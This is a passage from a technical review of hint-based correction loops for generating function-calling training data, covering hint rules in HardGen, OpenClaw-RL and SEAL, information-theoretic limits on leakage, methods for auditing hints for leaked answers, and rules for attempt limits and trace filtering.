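| Correction of the first wrong step | $L$ | 3 |
| All the correct steps | constant | 1 |

The largest drop comes from knowing where the first error is. The reasoner learns this from HardGen's call-by-call check before the verifier writes anything, but under FunReason-MT's formulas it can learn this only from a hint.

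### Three ways of writing the rules

HardGen, OpenClaw-RL and SEAL each limit hints differently. HardGen leaves most of the decision to the verifier. Its prompt forbids giving the answer "directly" but doesn't define the word. This clearly rules out printing the full call, but it's less clear whether the verifier may write "call `get_zipcode`" or supply one of the two zip codes. HardGen's sample hint identifies only the missing prerequisite, and it probably guides the verifier better than the rule does.

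*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists its restrictions on hints in much more detail. It uses hints for self-distillation instead of giving them to the reasoner for another attempt. A copy of the model reads the hint, and training moves the predictions of the original model, which doesn't see the hint, towards the copy's. If a hint contains an answer, training will push the model to predict that answer from a prompt that doesn't contain it.

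The prompt for the tool-using maths agent gives the hint writer the agent's action and what happened next, usually the tool's output. The hint must be one short sentence. It may not quote or paraphrase the agent's response, reveal the tool's output, or include worked reasoning. It also may not contain numbers, expressions, code or values that appear only in the tool's output. The hint can therefore only point to the concept or step that the agent probably missed. If the writer can't follow these rules, it must give no hint.

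The option to give no hint is useful because HardGen's verifier has to write one after every failure, even when the only way to fix the call is to reveal part of the correct one. With a rule like Wang and colleagues', the verifier could withhold the hint, and the pipeline could discard the example or send it for review.

Wang and colleagues use different rules for other tasks. For maths problems without tools, the hint writer sees the correct answer, under a heading that marks it as private, and may write only one abstract sentence. When an attempt has no final answer or runs out of space, the pipeline skips the writer and uses a fixed hint to be concise and answer promptly, which reveals nothing about the solution. For personal assistants, they prompt the writer for one to three "concrete and actionable" sentences and do not ban specifics. This makes sense because the assistant should learn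 the user's correction itself, such as a request to stop using bold text. With a zip code, the model should instead learn to look it up, since the number itself is of no use for the next request.

The only change the maths agent's rules would need for function calling is a ban on tool names, at least in the first hint. The rules already ban values and code. Naming a tool gives little help to an agent whose only tool runs code, but in the ticket request, choosing `get_zipcode` is a large part of the problem.

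SEAL avoids the problem of interpreting rules, because no model writes its hints. A program chooses from fixed templates and fills any gaps from the schema and the failed call. After an execution error, it can add one of three hints:

- For a missing argument, the hint names the required arguments that the call left out.
- For an unknown argument, the hint names it and tells the model to drop it.
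- For a wrongly typed argument, the hint tells the model to check the types in the schema again.

If the program can't parse a call, the hint explains the required format and lists the available tools. Other templates mark required arguments and allowed values in the schemas. No template has a slot for a reference call or the correct value of an argument.

These templates are safe but limited. The three hints for execution errors would not help with an invented zip code, which is present, correctly named and of the right type. One piece of SEAL's more general advice for recurring failures fits the ticket request well. It tells the model to resolve the stated prerequisite before retrying and to reuse exact values that tools have returned "rather than guessing". A reasoner that followed this would look up the zip codes, although the advice doesn't mention towns, tickets or zip codes.

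| Would the rules allow this hint? | HardGen | OpenClaw-RL, tool-using maths prompt | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Find out the zip codes first." | Yes | Yes | Only as general advice |
| "Call `get_zipcode` first." | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| "The zip code of Rivermist is 83214." | Unclear | No | No |
| The full call | No | No | No |

HardGen and OpenClaw-RL limit what a hint may say through instructions, which a model may fail to follow, so a pipeline still needs to check the hints for leaks. SEAL uses a program to enforce its limits, so they hold as long as the program works.

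### Why fixed templates can still leak

SEAL's program fills its templates without using the reference calls, but the choice of template depends on them. The program labels each turn of a conversation partly by comparing the results of the model's calls with those of the reference calls, and these labels affect which advice the model sees later. The choice can therefore reveal some information about the reference calls, and Hu and colleagues calculate an upper limit on how much.

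The unit is the bit, the information in one yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. Let $\mathcal L$ be the set of template configurations that the program can choose from. Then the templates added in one round carry at most

$$I(R_q;\tilde o\mid o,\mathcal F)\le\log_2|\mathcal L|$$

bits about the reference. Here $R_q$ is the reference for request $q$, including its calls, hidden argument values and final answer. The model's ordinary observations are $o$, the same observations with templates added are $\tilde o$, and $\mathcal F$ is the schemas. The proof is short. Anyone who knows the observations, the schemas and the chosen configuration can reconstruct everything the model reads. So the added text can't reveal more about the reference than the choice itself does, and a choice among $|\mathcal L|$ options carries at most $\log_2|\mathcal L|$ bits. With eight configurations,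 for instance, the limit is 3 bits.

The count of configurations has to cover every complete arrangement of templates that the model might see in a round. SEAL, for example, has five behavioural guidelines that the program can add to the prompt, such as one about checking the current state before changing it. Counting these as five options would give about 2.3 bits, but if the program can switch each guideline on or off separately, there are $2^5=32$ configurations and 5 bits. If the order can also vary, there are 326 configurations and about 8.3 bits.

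Hu and colleagues state that the bound doesn't rule out leakage. One bit is enough to decide between two candidates. For example, SEAL has one guideline to reply in plain text if no function clearly fits, and another that requires a call if a function can serve the request. On a task with a missing function, whether to make a call may be all the model has to decide. A program that picked between these guidelines by looking at the reference for that task would reveal the correct decision with a single bit.

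SEAL reduces this risk by basing its choice on failures in earlier rounds of training, each of which covers 256 attempts at 32 tasks. The advice therefore reflects the model's common errors, and any one task has little influence on it. A correction loop that chose templates by comparing each failed call with its own ground truth would lose this protection, even if it used the same wording.

Information also accumulates across hints, up to a limit of $T\log_2|\mathcal L|$ bits over $T$ rounds. Identifying one of the 80 calls in the guessing example takes $\log_2 80\approx6.32$ bits. HardGen allows three attempts per call, so the reasoner sees at most two hints for it. With nine templates to choose from, two hints can carry $2\log_2 9\approx6.34$ bits, which is just enough to give each of the 80 calls its own pair of templates out of the 81 possible pairs. If the reasoner knew which pair stood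 for which call, it could identify the full call even though neither template contained a tool name or a value.

Ordinary error messages aren't designed to encode the answer and carry much less than the maximum, but the information they reveal still accumulates over repeated attempts. If the guesser learns after each failure which field is wrong, its chance of success rises from 11.25% with three attempts to 100% with ten, because by then it has tried every tool and every value. If it learns only whether it passed or failed, its chance with ten attempts is 12.5%. A rule that looks safe for a single hint may therefore be unsafe when the attempt limit is high.

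Deleting old hints only partly prevents this. Sun and colleagues show their reasoner only the verifier's latest comment, but all the reasoner's earlier reasoning stays in the prompt, including the steps it wrote in response to earlier comments. Those steps can still contain information from the deleted comments.

Free-text hints have no useful limit of this kind. A five-digit zip code would carry $\log_2 100{,}000\approx16.6$ bits if all codes were equally likely, far more than is needed to identify one of the 80 calls. Templates are worth the loss of flexibility wherever they can describe the error. The verifier is then needed only for the remaining errors, mostly semantic ones that the tools don't report.

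### Too vague to help, or too precise to teach

Vague hints waste attempts. If a reasoner gets a call right 10% of the time and the hints make no difference, its chance of success within three attempts is 27%, the same as with plain retries. Only 2% of tasks with three such calls then succeed. If better hints raise the chance to 60% on the second and third attempts, 86% of the calls and 63% of the tasks succeed.

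Precise hints save more tasks but may make the resulting examples less useful for training. The most direct evidence comes from *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025), in which Chen, Peng and colleagues used RL to train three small models on maths and science problems. When every attempt at a problem failed, they added a hint and let the model try again. They compared four kinds of hint: an abstract cue about the knowledge required, the first quarter of a solution, an explanation of the correct answer, and the answer itself. In tests without hints, the models trained with abstract cues did best, and performance got worse as the training hints revealed more of the answer. Giving the answer hurt performance even though they prompted the model not to accept it blindly and to provide its own reasoning.

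The gains from good hints were modest. When models wrote their own abstract cues, their average scores over six benchmarks were 0.8 to 1.8 points higher than with the same training without hints. The gain reached 3.4 points for one of the three models when a stronger model wrote the cues. Hints of the same kind can therefore differ in quality, so developers who need better hints can try having a stronger model write them before allowing hints that reveal more.

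The results may not fully apply to function calling. A maths answer is usually one value at the end of a long solution, while a function call contains several parts that a hint can reveal separately. Chen and colleagues' models also learned by RL, and leaks might affect supervised fine-tuning on corrected examples differently. Still, the results are a good reason to start with abstract hints and require evidence before using more specific ones.

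Their method of writing the cues is also worth copying. Given the question and the correct answer, the model first explains why the answer is right. In a separate step, it turns this explanation into a general hint that leaves out the details. Using the explanation itself as the hint didn't work well. A verifier for function calls could likewise write a full diagnosis, which the reasoner never sees, and then reduce it to one sentence about the missing step.

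A pipeline can vary the level of detail in its hints from one failure to the next. *KnowRL* lists several RL methods that adjust the length of a hint to the difficulty of the problem or to recent rewards. A correction loop that allows three attempts per call has room for two hints. For the ticket request, it could start with "a dependency is missing" and, if that fails, add that the purchase needs zip codes. Calls that the reasoner fixes after the first hint then depend less on the verifier. If the pipeline saves the hint level with each example, its designers can later train separately on the examples fixed after one hint and those fixed after two, and compare the results.

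Sometimes no hint is both useful and safe. For example, the recorded search has a limit of 20 results, which the request never mentions. Given a vague hint, the model will use up its remaining attempts, and a precise hint has to include the 20. This failure points to a fault in the request, which the pipeline should rewrite or discard. The same applies whenever the only way to fix the call is to reveal an argument value that the model couldn't have found in the user's message or through any tool.

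## Checking hints for leaked answers

HardGen's prompt forbids the verifier to give the answer directly, but Hao and colleagues don't report checking whether the verifier follows this instruction. Xu and colleagues don't report a check for FunReason-MT either, and nobody else seems to have published an audit of either pipeline. An outside audit would be hard. Xu and colleagues have released their training data, but the training turn they print contains the request, the tools and the reasoning without the hints.

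Verifiers probably leak answers occasionally. In an experiment in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026), teacher models commented on a student model's answers, and a separate judge model looked for comments that made the problem trivial. It found leaks in at most 5% of the comments, and in fewer when the teacher hadn't seen the correct answer.

Even a low leak rate matters, because the loop keeps only successful attempts. Suppose 2% of hints leak the full call and always lead to a correct attempt, while the other 98% work 40% of the time. Leaks then account for almost 5% of the corrected calls. For hard calls, where hints that don't leak work only 10% of the time, leaks account for 17%. Auditors should sample the hints that preceded a success, and sample hard calls separately.

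The main checks, in order of increasing effort, are a text search, a second model, reading by hand, and a probe, which is a model used to test whether the answer can be recovered from the hint. Researchers developed these checks for other kinds of text, so the versions for function calls are proposals that still need testing.

### Searching for the answer's text

*In-Place Feedback* (2025) describes a simple filter, which scans each piece of feedback and masks any words that reveal the correct answer. For function calls, a search for every value in the ground-truth call would flag too much, since a hint that repeats "Rivermist" tells the reasoner nothing new. A better rule flags only values that the reasoner couldn't have known:

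```
known  = request + schemas + results of calls already made
answer = values in the recorded calls and results still to come
flag any value that is in the hint and in answer, but not in known
```

The search has to cover the next call and the rest of the trace. In the ticket request, the first recorded call is `get_zipcode(city="Rivermist")`, whose only value comes from the user. The zip code 83214 appears in that call's result and in the later purchase, so a search limited to the first call would miss a hint that revealed it. Once the lookup has run, a hint may mention 83214.

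The program must not count values from earlier hints as known, or a value leaked in one hint would pass the check in the next. The description of the advanced tool also comes from the trace, so it shouldn't count as known either, and the pipeline should check it like any other hint. Tool names need a separate rule because they all appear in the schemas. The program could flag a hint that names the next correct tool when the failed call didn't use that tool.

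Leaks can also come from text that isn't meant as a hint. *Self-Reflective APIs* (2026), which compares kinds of error messages for AI agents, reports that the ordinary messages in the baseline already contained the answer. The agents also received a note meant to remind the experimenters what success looked like, which said to replace coconut milk with regular milk or cream. An automated check now fails if it finds any leak. A correction loop could run the same check on everything in the reasoner's prompt, including tool errors.

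Searching for each value separately matters because part of an answer can be enough for a model to work out the rest. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave weaker models increasingly long portions of a stronger model's reasoning and made them answer immediately. On maths problems with a single number as the answer, 94.5% of the first correct answers came only after that number had appeared in the text. On logic puzzles with answers in several parts, 40.1% of the first correct answers came before the complete answer had appeared. A function call with several arguments is more like the puzzles, because its answer also has several parts.

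Some matches will be accidental, especially for short values such as 1 or `true`, so the search needs a control. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) searched software bug reports for the name or path of the file that a model was supposed to find. It found one in 31.7% of the benchmark's reports, but also in 28.6% of comparable reports from outside the benchmark. For hints, a suitable control is a set written by a verifier that hasn't seen the ground truth. If the search also flags 3% of those, a 3% rate among the real hints is little evidence of leaks.

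Searching hints for the right tool's name can't catch a paraphrase. For example, FunReason-MT's first hint for the ticket request describes `get_zipcode` without naming it. A search also can't catch hints that reveal the answer by elimination. If five tools could come first, one hint might rule out two and the next hint two more, which leaves only the right tool even though neither hint names it.

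### Asking a second model

A second model can recognise paraphrases, but which hints it flags depends on its definition of a leak. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) includes a prompt for a model that judges hints on maths problems. The judge is given the correct answer and flags a hint only if it states that answer or something mathematically equivalent, so "partial setups" are allowed. With the same definition, a judge of function calls would pass a hint that named the right tool or gave one of the two zip codes.

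*Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) describes a stricter rule that would suit function calls better. A model that knows how research proposals turned out writes advice for judging new ones, and an auditor rejects advice so specific that it effectively identifies one proposal. Such a rule would allow the hint "get the required inputs before calling a tool" but reject "the first town's code begins with 83".

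The judge of a function-call hint should have the request, the schemas, the earlier tool results and the recorded trace as input, and should check the tool and each argument separately for leaks. If a hint contains 83214, the judge can't distinguish a leaked value from an example zip code without the trace.

Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, used a second model in a loop much like HardGen's. They wanted to train a small model to write hints that help larger models answer multiple-choice questions about images. For each training hint, they gave GPT-5 the correct answer and a larger model's wrong response. A second GPT-5 acted as editor, and then the larger model tried the question with the hint. The loop ran for up to three rounds.

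The editor enforced four rules. A hint couldn't leak the answer, express certainty, or include unnecessary reasoning, and it had to compare at least two plausible alternatives. The editor revised 8.4% of the first-round proposals. Hou and colleagues dropped the 2.6% of all proposed hints that still broke a rule after the loop.

Both figures cover all four rules, so neither is a leak rate. They also don't show how many leaks the editor missed, and an editor that is the same model as the writer may overlook the same leaks. A pipeline could estimate the share of leaks missed by inserting known leaks into some hints, including paraphrased ones, and counting how many the editor finds.

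### Reading hints by hand

Hou and colleagues also read 100 randomly chosen hints alongside their questions and answer options, and found none that revealed or implied the correct answer. This is reassuring, but the true leak rate could still be about 3%. If 3% of all hints leaked, a sample of 100 would contain no leaks with probability $0.97^{100}\approx 4.8\%$. In general, finding no leaks in $n$ hints puts the rate below roughly $3/n$ with 95% confidence, so showing that it is below 0.5% would take about 600 hints with no leaks.

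Those 100 hints also came from the trained hint writer, which never sees the correct answer. The hints GPT-5 wrote with access to the answer are the most like a verifier's, but only the editor checked them. The clean sample is therefore weak evidence that verifiers with access to the answer won't leak it.

Whoever checks a hint also has to know what the reasoner already knows. In one of Hou and colleagues' examples, the question is which vehicle a man is riding: a tractor, a bike, a plane or a car. The larger model wrongly chose the bike. The hint begins "Tractor vs bike" and suggests looking at the wheels and handlebars. The larger model gets this hint without being told that its earlier answer was wrong, so it still has to choose. In a correction loop, the reasoner would know that "bike" had failed, so the same hint would reveal that the answer is "tractor". Similarly, a hint to consider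 whether `buy_tickets` or `get_zipcode` should come first reveals that the answer is `get_zipcode` if the reasoner has just failed with `buy_tickets`.

People also disagree about what counts as a leak. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) studied written explanations of the answers to commonsense questions from two datasets. When they asked three raters whether each explanation leaked the answer, agreement was only 0.26 for one dataset and 0.30 for the other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then hid the questions and had raters guess the answers from the explanations and the options. Agreement rose to 0.73, and the raters guessed correctly for 43% of the explanations in one dataset and 78% in the other. Readers checking function-call hints should probably do the same, and try to write the call from the hint instead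 of rating it.

### Recovering the answer from the hint

A probe automates this guessing. The idea comes from research on scoring explanations. If explanations are scored by how much they help a model predict the answer, one that just states the answer scores best. In 2020, Hase and colleagues proposed dividing explanations by whether a model could predict the answer from the explanation alone, scoring the two groups separately and averaging the results. This fails if every explanation leaks, because one group is then empty.

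Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, tried to remove the leak from the score. They train a small model to predict the answer from the explanation alone and identify the words it relies on most. Another model rewrites those words to fit each possible answer. Finally, they train a scoring model on all the versions and penalise it for relying on anything that changes between them. The table gives their scores on true-or-false questions:

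| Explanation | RORA | Without the steps against leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 0.115 | 0.121 |
| Relevant facts and the answer | 0.119 | 0.673 |
| Only the answer | 0.038 | 0.673 |

With RORA, stating the answer adds almost nothing to a rationale's score. Jiang and colleagues chose a small model for the first step because it can't learn to reason from the facts, so the words it relies on probably leak the answer. Checking hints also requires a weak probe, because a strong one might work out the right function call from a hint that doesn't leak it.

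Hou and colleagues trained probes to predict the answer without seeing the image or the question. A control probe saw only the four answer options, and a second probe also saw the hint. They built both probes in three designs. Two used a fixed text encoder with either a linear classifier or a small neural network on top, and the third also trained the encoder. The table shows accuracy on held-out questions, where chance is 25%. There are three sets of hints because the hint writer tailors its hints to the model that will read them.

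| Probe | Options only | With hints for Claude 4.5 Haiku | With hints for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | With hints for GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 24.6% | 22.4% | 23.7% | 26.1% |
| Small network | 25.7% | 23.6% | 23.4% | 23.5% |
| Trained encoder | 27.4% | 28.6% | 23.9% | 30.5% |

No hint set improved accuracy significantly. But the results for the trained encoder are imprecise, and the highest figure, 30.5%, has a 95% interval of 22.9% to 37.3%. The probes may also be too weak to find a leak, since the encoder compresses the hints into 384 numbers before they reach the classifier. Hou and colleagues don't report testing the probes on hints with the answer deliberately added. Without such a test, it's hard to tell whether a negative result means that the hints don't leak the answer or that the probes missed it.

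Hou and colleagues also tried a much stronger reader, having the larger models answer the questions without the image, once with the hint and once without it. Across three models and four benchmarks, the hint raised accuracy in 10 of 12 cases, by up to 6.3 points. They consider this a mild cue because accuracy remained 24 to 44 points below the result with both hint and image, but most of that gap may come from the missing image. Comparing the gains is more informative. For GPT-5 Nano on the main benchmark, the hint added 3.75 points both with and without the image. These equal gains leave open the possibility that the hints work by leaking answers, but they don't show it, because a model that can't see the image has more errors left to fix.

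Their last test is more convincing. They selected the questions that the hint writer itself would get wrong and checked whether the larger models chose its wrong answer more often with the hint than without it. This did not happen in any of the 12 cases.

### A probe for function calls

To test a verifier's hints, a pipeline could give a model the hint and the tool list without the user's request, and ask for the next call. The baseline is the same model's success with the tool list alone. With 400 hints and a baseline of 10%, the standard error is

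$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10\times0.90}{400}}=0.015,$$

or 1.5 percentage points. A success rate of 12% is only 1.3 standard errors above the baseline and shows little. A rate of 20% is more than six standard errors above it and shows that the hints give away information about the call. This assumes a precisely measured baseline. If the baseline also comes from only 400 attempts, 20% is still about four standard errors higher.

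A success rate of 12% doesn't rule out leaks, though. If 2% of the hints leaked the full call and the rest had no effect, the expected success rate would be 11.8%. Detecting such a small rise reliably takes a few thousand hints. With 2,500 hints, the standard error falls to 0.6 percentage points.

The success rate can also rise without a leak. HardGen's sample hint mentions `buy_tickets` and zip codes, so a model with the tool list could guess that `get_zipcode` comes next. A hint might also repeat a town's name from the hidden request. The pipeline should score the tool and each argument separately, and not count values from the request as leaks. Hints from a verifier without the ground truth provide a second baseline for how much the probe can learn from legitimate advice.

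To detect elimination, the probe needs all the hints for a call, along with the failed attempts.

Hou and colleagues' test with wrong answers suggests another check, which doesn't need a probe. The pipeline could show the verifier a false ground truth, for example by changing Rivermist's zip code from 83214 to 83297, while the tools still return 83214. If the reasoner then writes 83297, it almost certainly got the number from a hint. This check would catch values that the verifier paraphrased or spelled out in words, but it would miss a leaked tool name unless the pipeline changed the tool as well. The pipeline would have to discard these test runs.

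A pipeline that has found leaks can estimate how much they affected its results. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) ranked models by how well their partial reasoning helped weaker models. They then repeated the ranking using only the text before the correct answer first appeared, and the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.84. A correction loop could similarly exclude every flagged hint and recount how many calls the remaining hints corrected. It should also compare the excluded tasks with the rest. In the audit of bug reports, the reports left after filtering were much shorter than the excluded ones (172 words against 328), so removing leaks had also changed the kind of task that remained.

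## Limiting attempts and deciding which results to keep

A correction loop needs a rule for when to give up on a call and a rule for which results to keep. In HardGen, the reasoner gets three attempts per call, and the pipeline keeps a trace only if every call in it is correct.

### Why the loop needs a limit

The obvious reason to limit attempts is to save compute, but a limit does so only if some calls are hopeless. If failures were only bad luck, retrying until each call succeeded would take the fewest attempts per complete trace. Suppose a task takes eight calls and every attempt has a 60% chance of success, regardless of earlier failures. With one attempt per call, nearly every trace fails somewhere, and the reasoner makes about 146 attempts for each complete trace. With three attempts per call it makes 17, and with no limit it makes 13.

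Many failures recur when the model tries again. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model almost always solved about 40% of the problems in a maths dataset and nearly always failed on about 18%. On some of the problems it usually failed, it gave nearly the same wrong answer every time. Without a limit on attempts, a loop could retry such a problem forever.

Hints should help with this, but they help less in later rounds. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a loop much like HardGen's on questions in maths, science and general knowledge. A feedback model that had the correct answer commented on each failure, and the solver got up to ten attempts. Accuracy typically rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then slowed. On multiple-choice questions, the solvers often kept choosing the same one or two wrong options. Some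 repetition was to be expected, because four of the five solvers ran at temperature zero, where a model picks its most likely next word. But Jiang and colleagues also tried raising the temperature and ruling out earlier wrong answers, and the solvers still fell short of what the feedback should have allowed.

Longer loops also make prompts longer. In *Feedback Friction*, the prompt contains every earlier answer with its feedback, so a solver that uses all ten attempts processes 0 + 1 + … + 9 = 45 earlier answers in total, compared with three for a solver that uses three attempts. Every further hint can also reveal more of the ground truth. A success on the tenth attempt therefore takes more compute than one on the second and is weaker evidence of reasoning.

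The limit can vary by task. *EvoCUA* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, adjusts the number of attempts to the agent's current success rate on each task, to spend less computing on tasks it already solves efficiently. A pipeline can also delay the hints. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that writes hints only for questions where every attempt in a group has failed. If each attempt without a hint succeeds 60% of the time, a loop that gives a hint after the first failure does so for 40% of calls, while waiting for a second failure reduces this to 16%.

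### How HardGen arrived at three attempts

Hao and colleagues compared three models of about 30 billion parameters for generating their data: QwQ-32B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. Each generated 2,000 trajectories with the same settings. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking had the highest rate of correct calls at every attempt limit and reached 89% with three attempts. It is faster than the others because it uses only 3 billion of its parameters at a time. Hao and colleagues set the attempt limit to $K_{\max}=3$ as a good balance between quality and compute.

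They also tested the choice of model by training Qwen3-4B on data from each generator. Its BFCL multi-turn score was 52.37 with data from QwQ-32B, 58.29 with data from Qwen3-32B and 63.13 with data from the chosen model. They report no such comparison for the attempt limit. Three attempts produce many correct calls, as the 89% shows, but a student might learn more from data made with a limit of two, where the reasoner sees fewer hints.

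It's also unclear whether the 89% refers to single calls or to whole traces. If it refers to calls, and calls fail independently, about 70% of three-call traces and 39% of eight-call traces would pass. The figure also doesn't show how much the hints contributed. If attempts were independent, a reasoner that succeeds on 52% of them would also reach 89% within three attempts without hints.

### The test without descriptions

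In the test without the advanced tool's description, attempts after the second barely raised correctness, which stayed below 32%. With four attempts, the best and worst of the three models were only 2.5 points apart.

The reasoner almost never recovered after failing twice, which would be unlikely if its attempts were independent. If 31% of calls succeed within two independent attempts, each attempt succeeds 17% of the time, and a third should add almost 12 points. The lack of recovery fits the earlier explanation that many requests leave out details of the recorded calls, which would also explain why the three models did about equally badly.

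The paper's wording doesn't settle whether the verifier was on. Hao and colleagues conclude that models can't refine their choices "through reasoning alone", which could mean without feedback or only without the description. They present the test as the counterpart of the first one, which suggests that they removed only the description. The answer matters for what the test shows about leaks:

- If the verifier was on, its second and third hints rescued almost nothing, although it had the correct call. It can't have leaked full calls often, since the reasoner could have copied them.
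- If the verifier was off, the test measured plain retries and says nothing about the verifier's hints.

In both cases the description has a much larger effect than the verifier's feedback, which adds about 12 points for the same model in a separate comparison. A clearer experiment would run the same requests with the description only, the verifier only, both, and neither.

### Keeping a trace only if every call is correct

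Suppose a trace is kept only if every call is correct within the attempt limit. If each call meets this condition with probability $q$, independently of the others, a trace of $M$ calls is kept with probability $q^M$. If each attempt has an independent 60% chance of being correct, $q$ is 0.6 with one attempt and $1-0.4^3=0.936$ with three.

The table shows how many traces survive without any hints. In every row, the average chance of success on a first attempt is 60%.

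| Success per attempt | Attempts allowed | Three-call traces kept | Eight-call traces kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on average, however it varies between calls | 1 | 21.6% | 1.7% |
| 60% for every call | 3 | 82.0% | 58.9% |
| 90% for half the calls, 30% for the rest | 3 | 56.8% | 22.1% |
| 100% for 60% of the calls, 0% for the rest | 3 | 21.6% | 1.7% |

If attempts are independent, plain retries multiply the number of eight-call traces by 35, an increase that a pipeline's designers might easily credit to their hints. But retries help less when some calls are much harder than others, and in the last row they don't help at all.

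The rule also discards correct calls. Hao and colleagues split their trajectories at each assistant response and train on one response at a time, so a correct call could serve as an example even if a later call failed. In the second row of the table, the pipeline discards 41% of the eight-call traces, which contain about 22% of all the calls the reasoner got right.

In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) tested a way to keep the useful steps from failed software engineering runs. The usual filter discards failed runs entirely, which would have removed about 61% of their dataset. They took 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs and had Claude 4 Sonnet label each step of the failed ones. During training, they left the harmful steps in the student model's context but masked them so that it didn't learn to reproduce them. The student then solved 32.2% of the benchmark's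 tasks, compared with 30.9% after training on the successful runs alone and 28.5% after training on all the runs without masking.

The gain over successful runs alone is small, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 2.3 points. The model also labelled steps poorly, finding only 28% of the harmful ones in a hand-labelled sample. A function-calling pipeline would not need such a labeller, because it has already compared every call with the ground truth. It could keep the calls before the one that failed.

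*Hint Tuning* (2026) reports a larger benefit from keeping failures. A model trained on 1,000 maths solutions, right and wrong, scored 50.0% on problems from the AIME25 competition and 53.3% on those from HMMT25, while a model trained on only the 421 correct solutions scored 43.3% and 33.3%. The correct-only set had lost many of the long, exploratory solutions to hard problems, but it was also less than half the size, which could explain much of the difference. In Slinko and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, adding unmasked failures made the student worse despite doubling the data. For function calls, it's safer to keep only the correct part of a failed trace, because supervised fine-tuning on a wrong call trains the student to make it.

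### How filtering changes the data

Surviving traces tend to be shorter than discarded ones because every call in a trace must succeed. Suppose a pipeline starts with equal numbers of three-call and eight-call traces, and each attempt at a call has a 60% chance of success. The three-call traces then make up 93% of the survivors with one attempt per call and 58% with three. HardGen's final traces contain one to eight calls, with an average of 3.21, and 62.1% have at least three. The size of this effect in HardGen's data is unknown because Hao and colleagues don't report the lengths of the discarded traces. A pipeline can compensate by generating more long traces. If 89% of calls end up correct, it needs to generate about 1.8 times as many eight-call traces as three-call traces to keep equal numbers of each.

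Long traces that survive are also the most likely to contain hints. If the reasoner gets three attempts at each call and each attempt has a 60% chance of success, 74% of surviving three-call traces and 97% of surviving eight-call traces contain at least one call that it first got wrong. In a correction loop, each of those failures produces a hint. Removing every trace with a hint would leave almost no long ones, so it makes more sense to filter individual calls.

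Filtering also discards valid alternatives. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, people re-judged 200 BFCL tasks and disagreed with the official scorer on 40. Some of the scorer's errors came from differences in punctuation or in parts of the simulated world unrelated to the task. HardGen's exact comparison of calls has a similar weakness, so the results it keeps will tend to follow the sampler's usual patterns.

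Finally, the filter keeps calls copied from a hint along with calls that the reasoner worked out. This matters for training because Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, found that correct reasoning written towards a known answer can harm the student model. To tell the two kinds of call apart, a filter needs information about how the reasoner reached them.

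### Filters beyond correctness

For each call, the pipeline should first record the number of attempts, the type of every hint in the prompt (including hints for earlier calls) and the result of any leak check. This adds almost no overhead, and most of the other filters depend on these records. Tool-Veritas, a benchmark introduced in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, similarly counts first-attempt successes separately from successes after a repair.

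Calls solved only on the last attempt came after the most hints, so they are the most likely to depend on a leak or on elimination. They are also among the hardest calls, which the loop is meant to recover. If each attempt succeeds 60% of the time, they make up about 10% of the successful calls, but dropping every trace that contains one would remove 28% of the surviving three-call traces and 58% of the eight-call traces. That would leave the same data as a limit of two attempts, while still requiring the extra attempts to be run. Dropping only the calls keeps the rest of the trace.

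This filter is still a proposal for function calling. The closest test is in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), which filters maths training data by how each trace was produced. Removing 121 traces with generation failures, such as a leaked block of reasoning, raised the trained model's number of high-scoring attempts from 25 to 41. Then removing 219 traces that had received the strongest hints without making progress barely changed that number (45), but the model ended 927 of 1,440 attempts by itself, up from 820. So records of how a trace was produced can identify harmful examples. But the 219 traces had made no progress, whereas a function call solved on the last attempt is correct, so dropping it may do more harm than good.

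After a success, the pipeline could delete the hints and ask the model for the call again. It would also have to delete the advanced tool's description, since that is a hint too. If the model succeeds again, the call doesn't depend on a leaked value, and the pipeline has new reasoning that the model wrote without help.

The weakness of this filter is that the reasoner's weights haven't changed, so redoing a call without the hints is just another plain attempt. A call that it gets right 10% of the time will fail four such attempts in a row 66% of the time, so the filter would remove most of the hard calls that the hints had corrected. A stronger model could redo the calls instead. Its success would show that the request contains enough information, but not that the original reasoning was sound.

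Some pipelines already filter by repeated attempts. *SlimSearcher* (2026), which trains web-search agents, runs each query four times and keeps it only if some runs succeed and others fail. It then trains on the most efficient successful run, which also favors short solutions. Using the redo to test hinted function calls is still only a proposal.

**Searching the reasoning for the answer.** Lee and colleagues tested a filter of this kind on 935 correct maths solutions that a model had written with the answer in its prompt. They separated out the solutions that stated the answer in the first fifth of the reasoning. A student model trained on these scored 64.2% on a maths benchmark, and one trained on the rest scored 86.2%. The filter removed much of the harm but not all of it, since students trained on solutions to the same problems written without the answer in the prompt scored 94% to 95%.

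In function calling, an early mention of the answer is weaker evidence of a leak, because a good plan for the ticket request names `get_zipcode` at the start. A value the reasoner had no legitimate way to know, such as 83214 before the lookup has run, is stronger evidence. The text search for leaked hints would also work on the reasoning, but nobody seems to have tested whether using it there improves a student model.

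**Keeping calls that the model is unsure of.** In LoopTool, Zhang and colleagues favoured correct calls with high perplexity, meaning those to which the model had given a low probability. Using randomly chosen correct calls instead lowered the BFCL multi-turn score from 49.00 to 46.25 in the second round of training and from 49.75 to 48.90 in the third. This is a reason to remove easy examples before hard ones, although LoopTool's correct calls had not needed hints.

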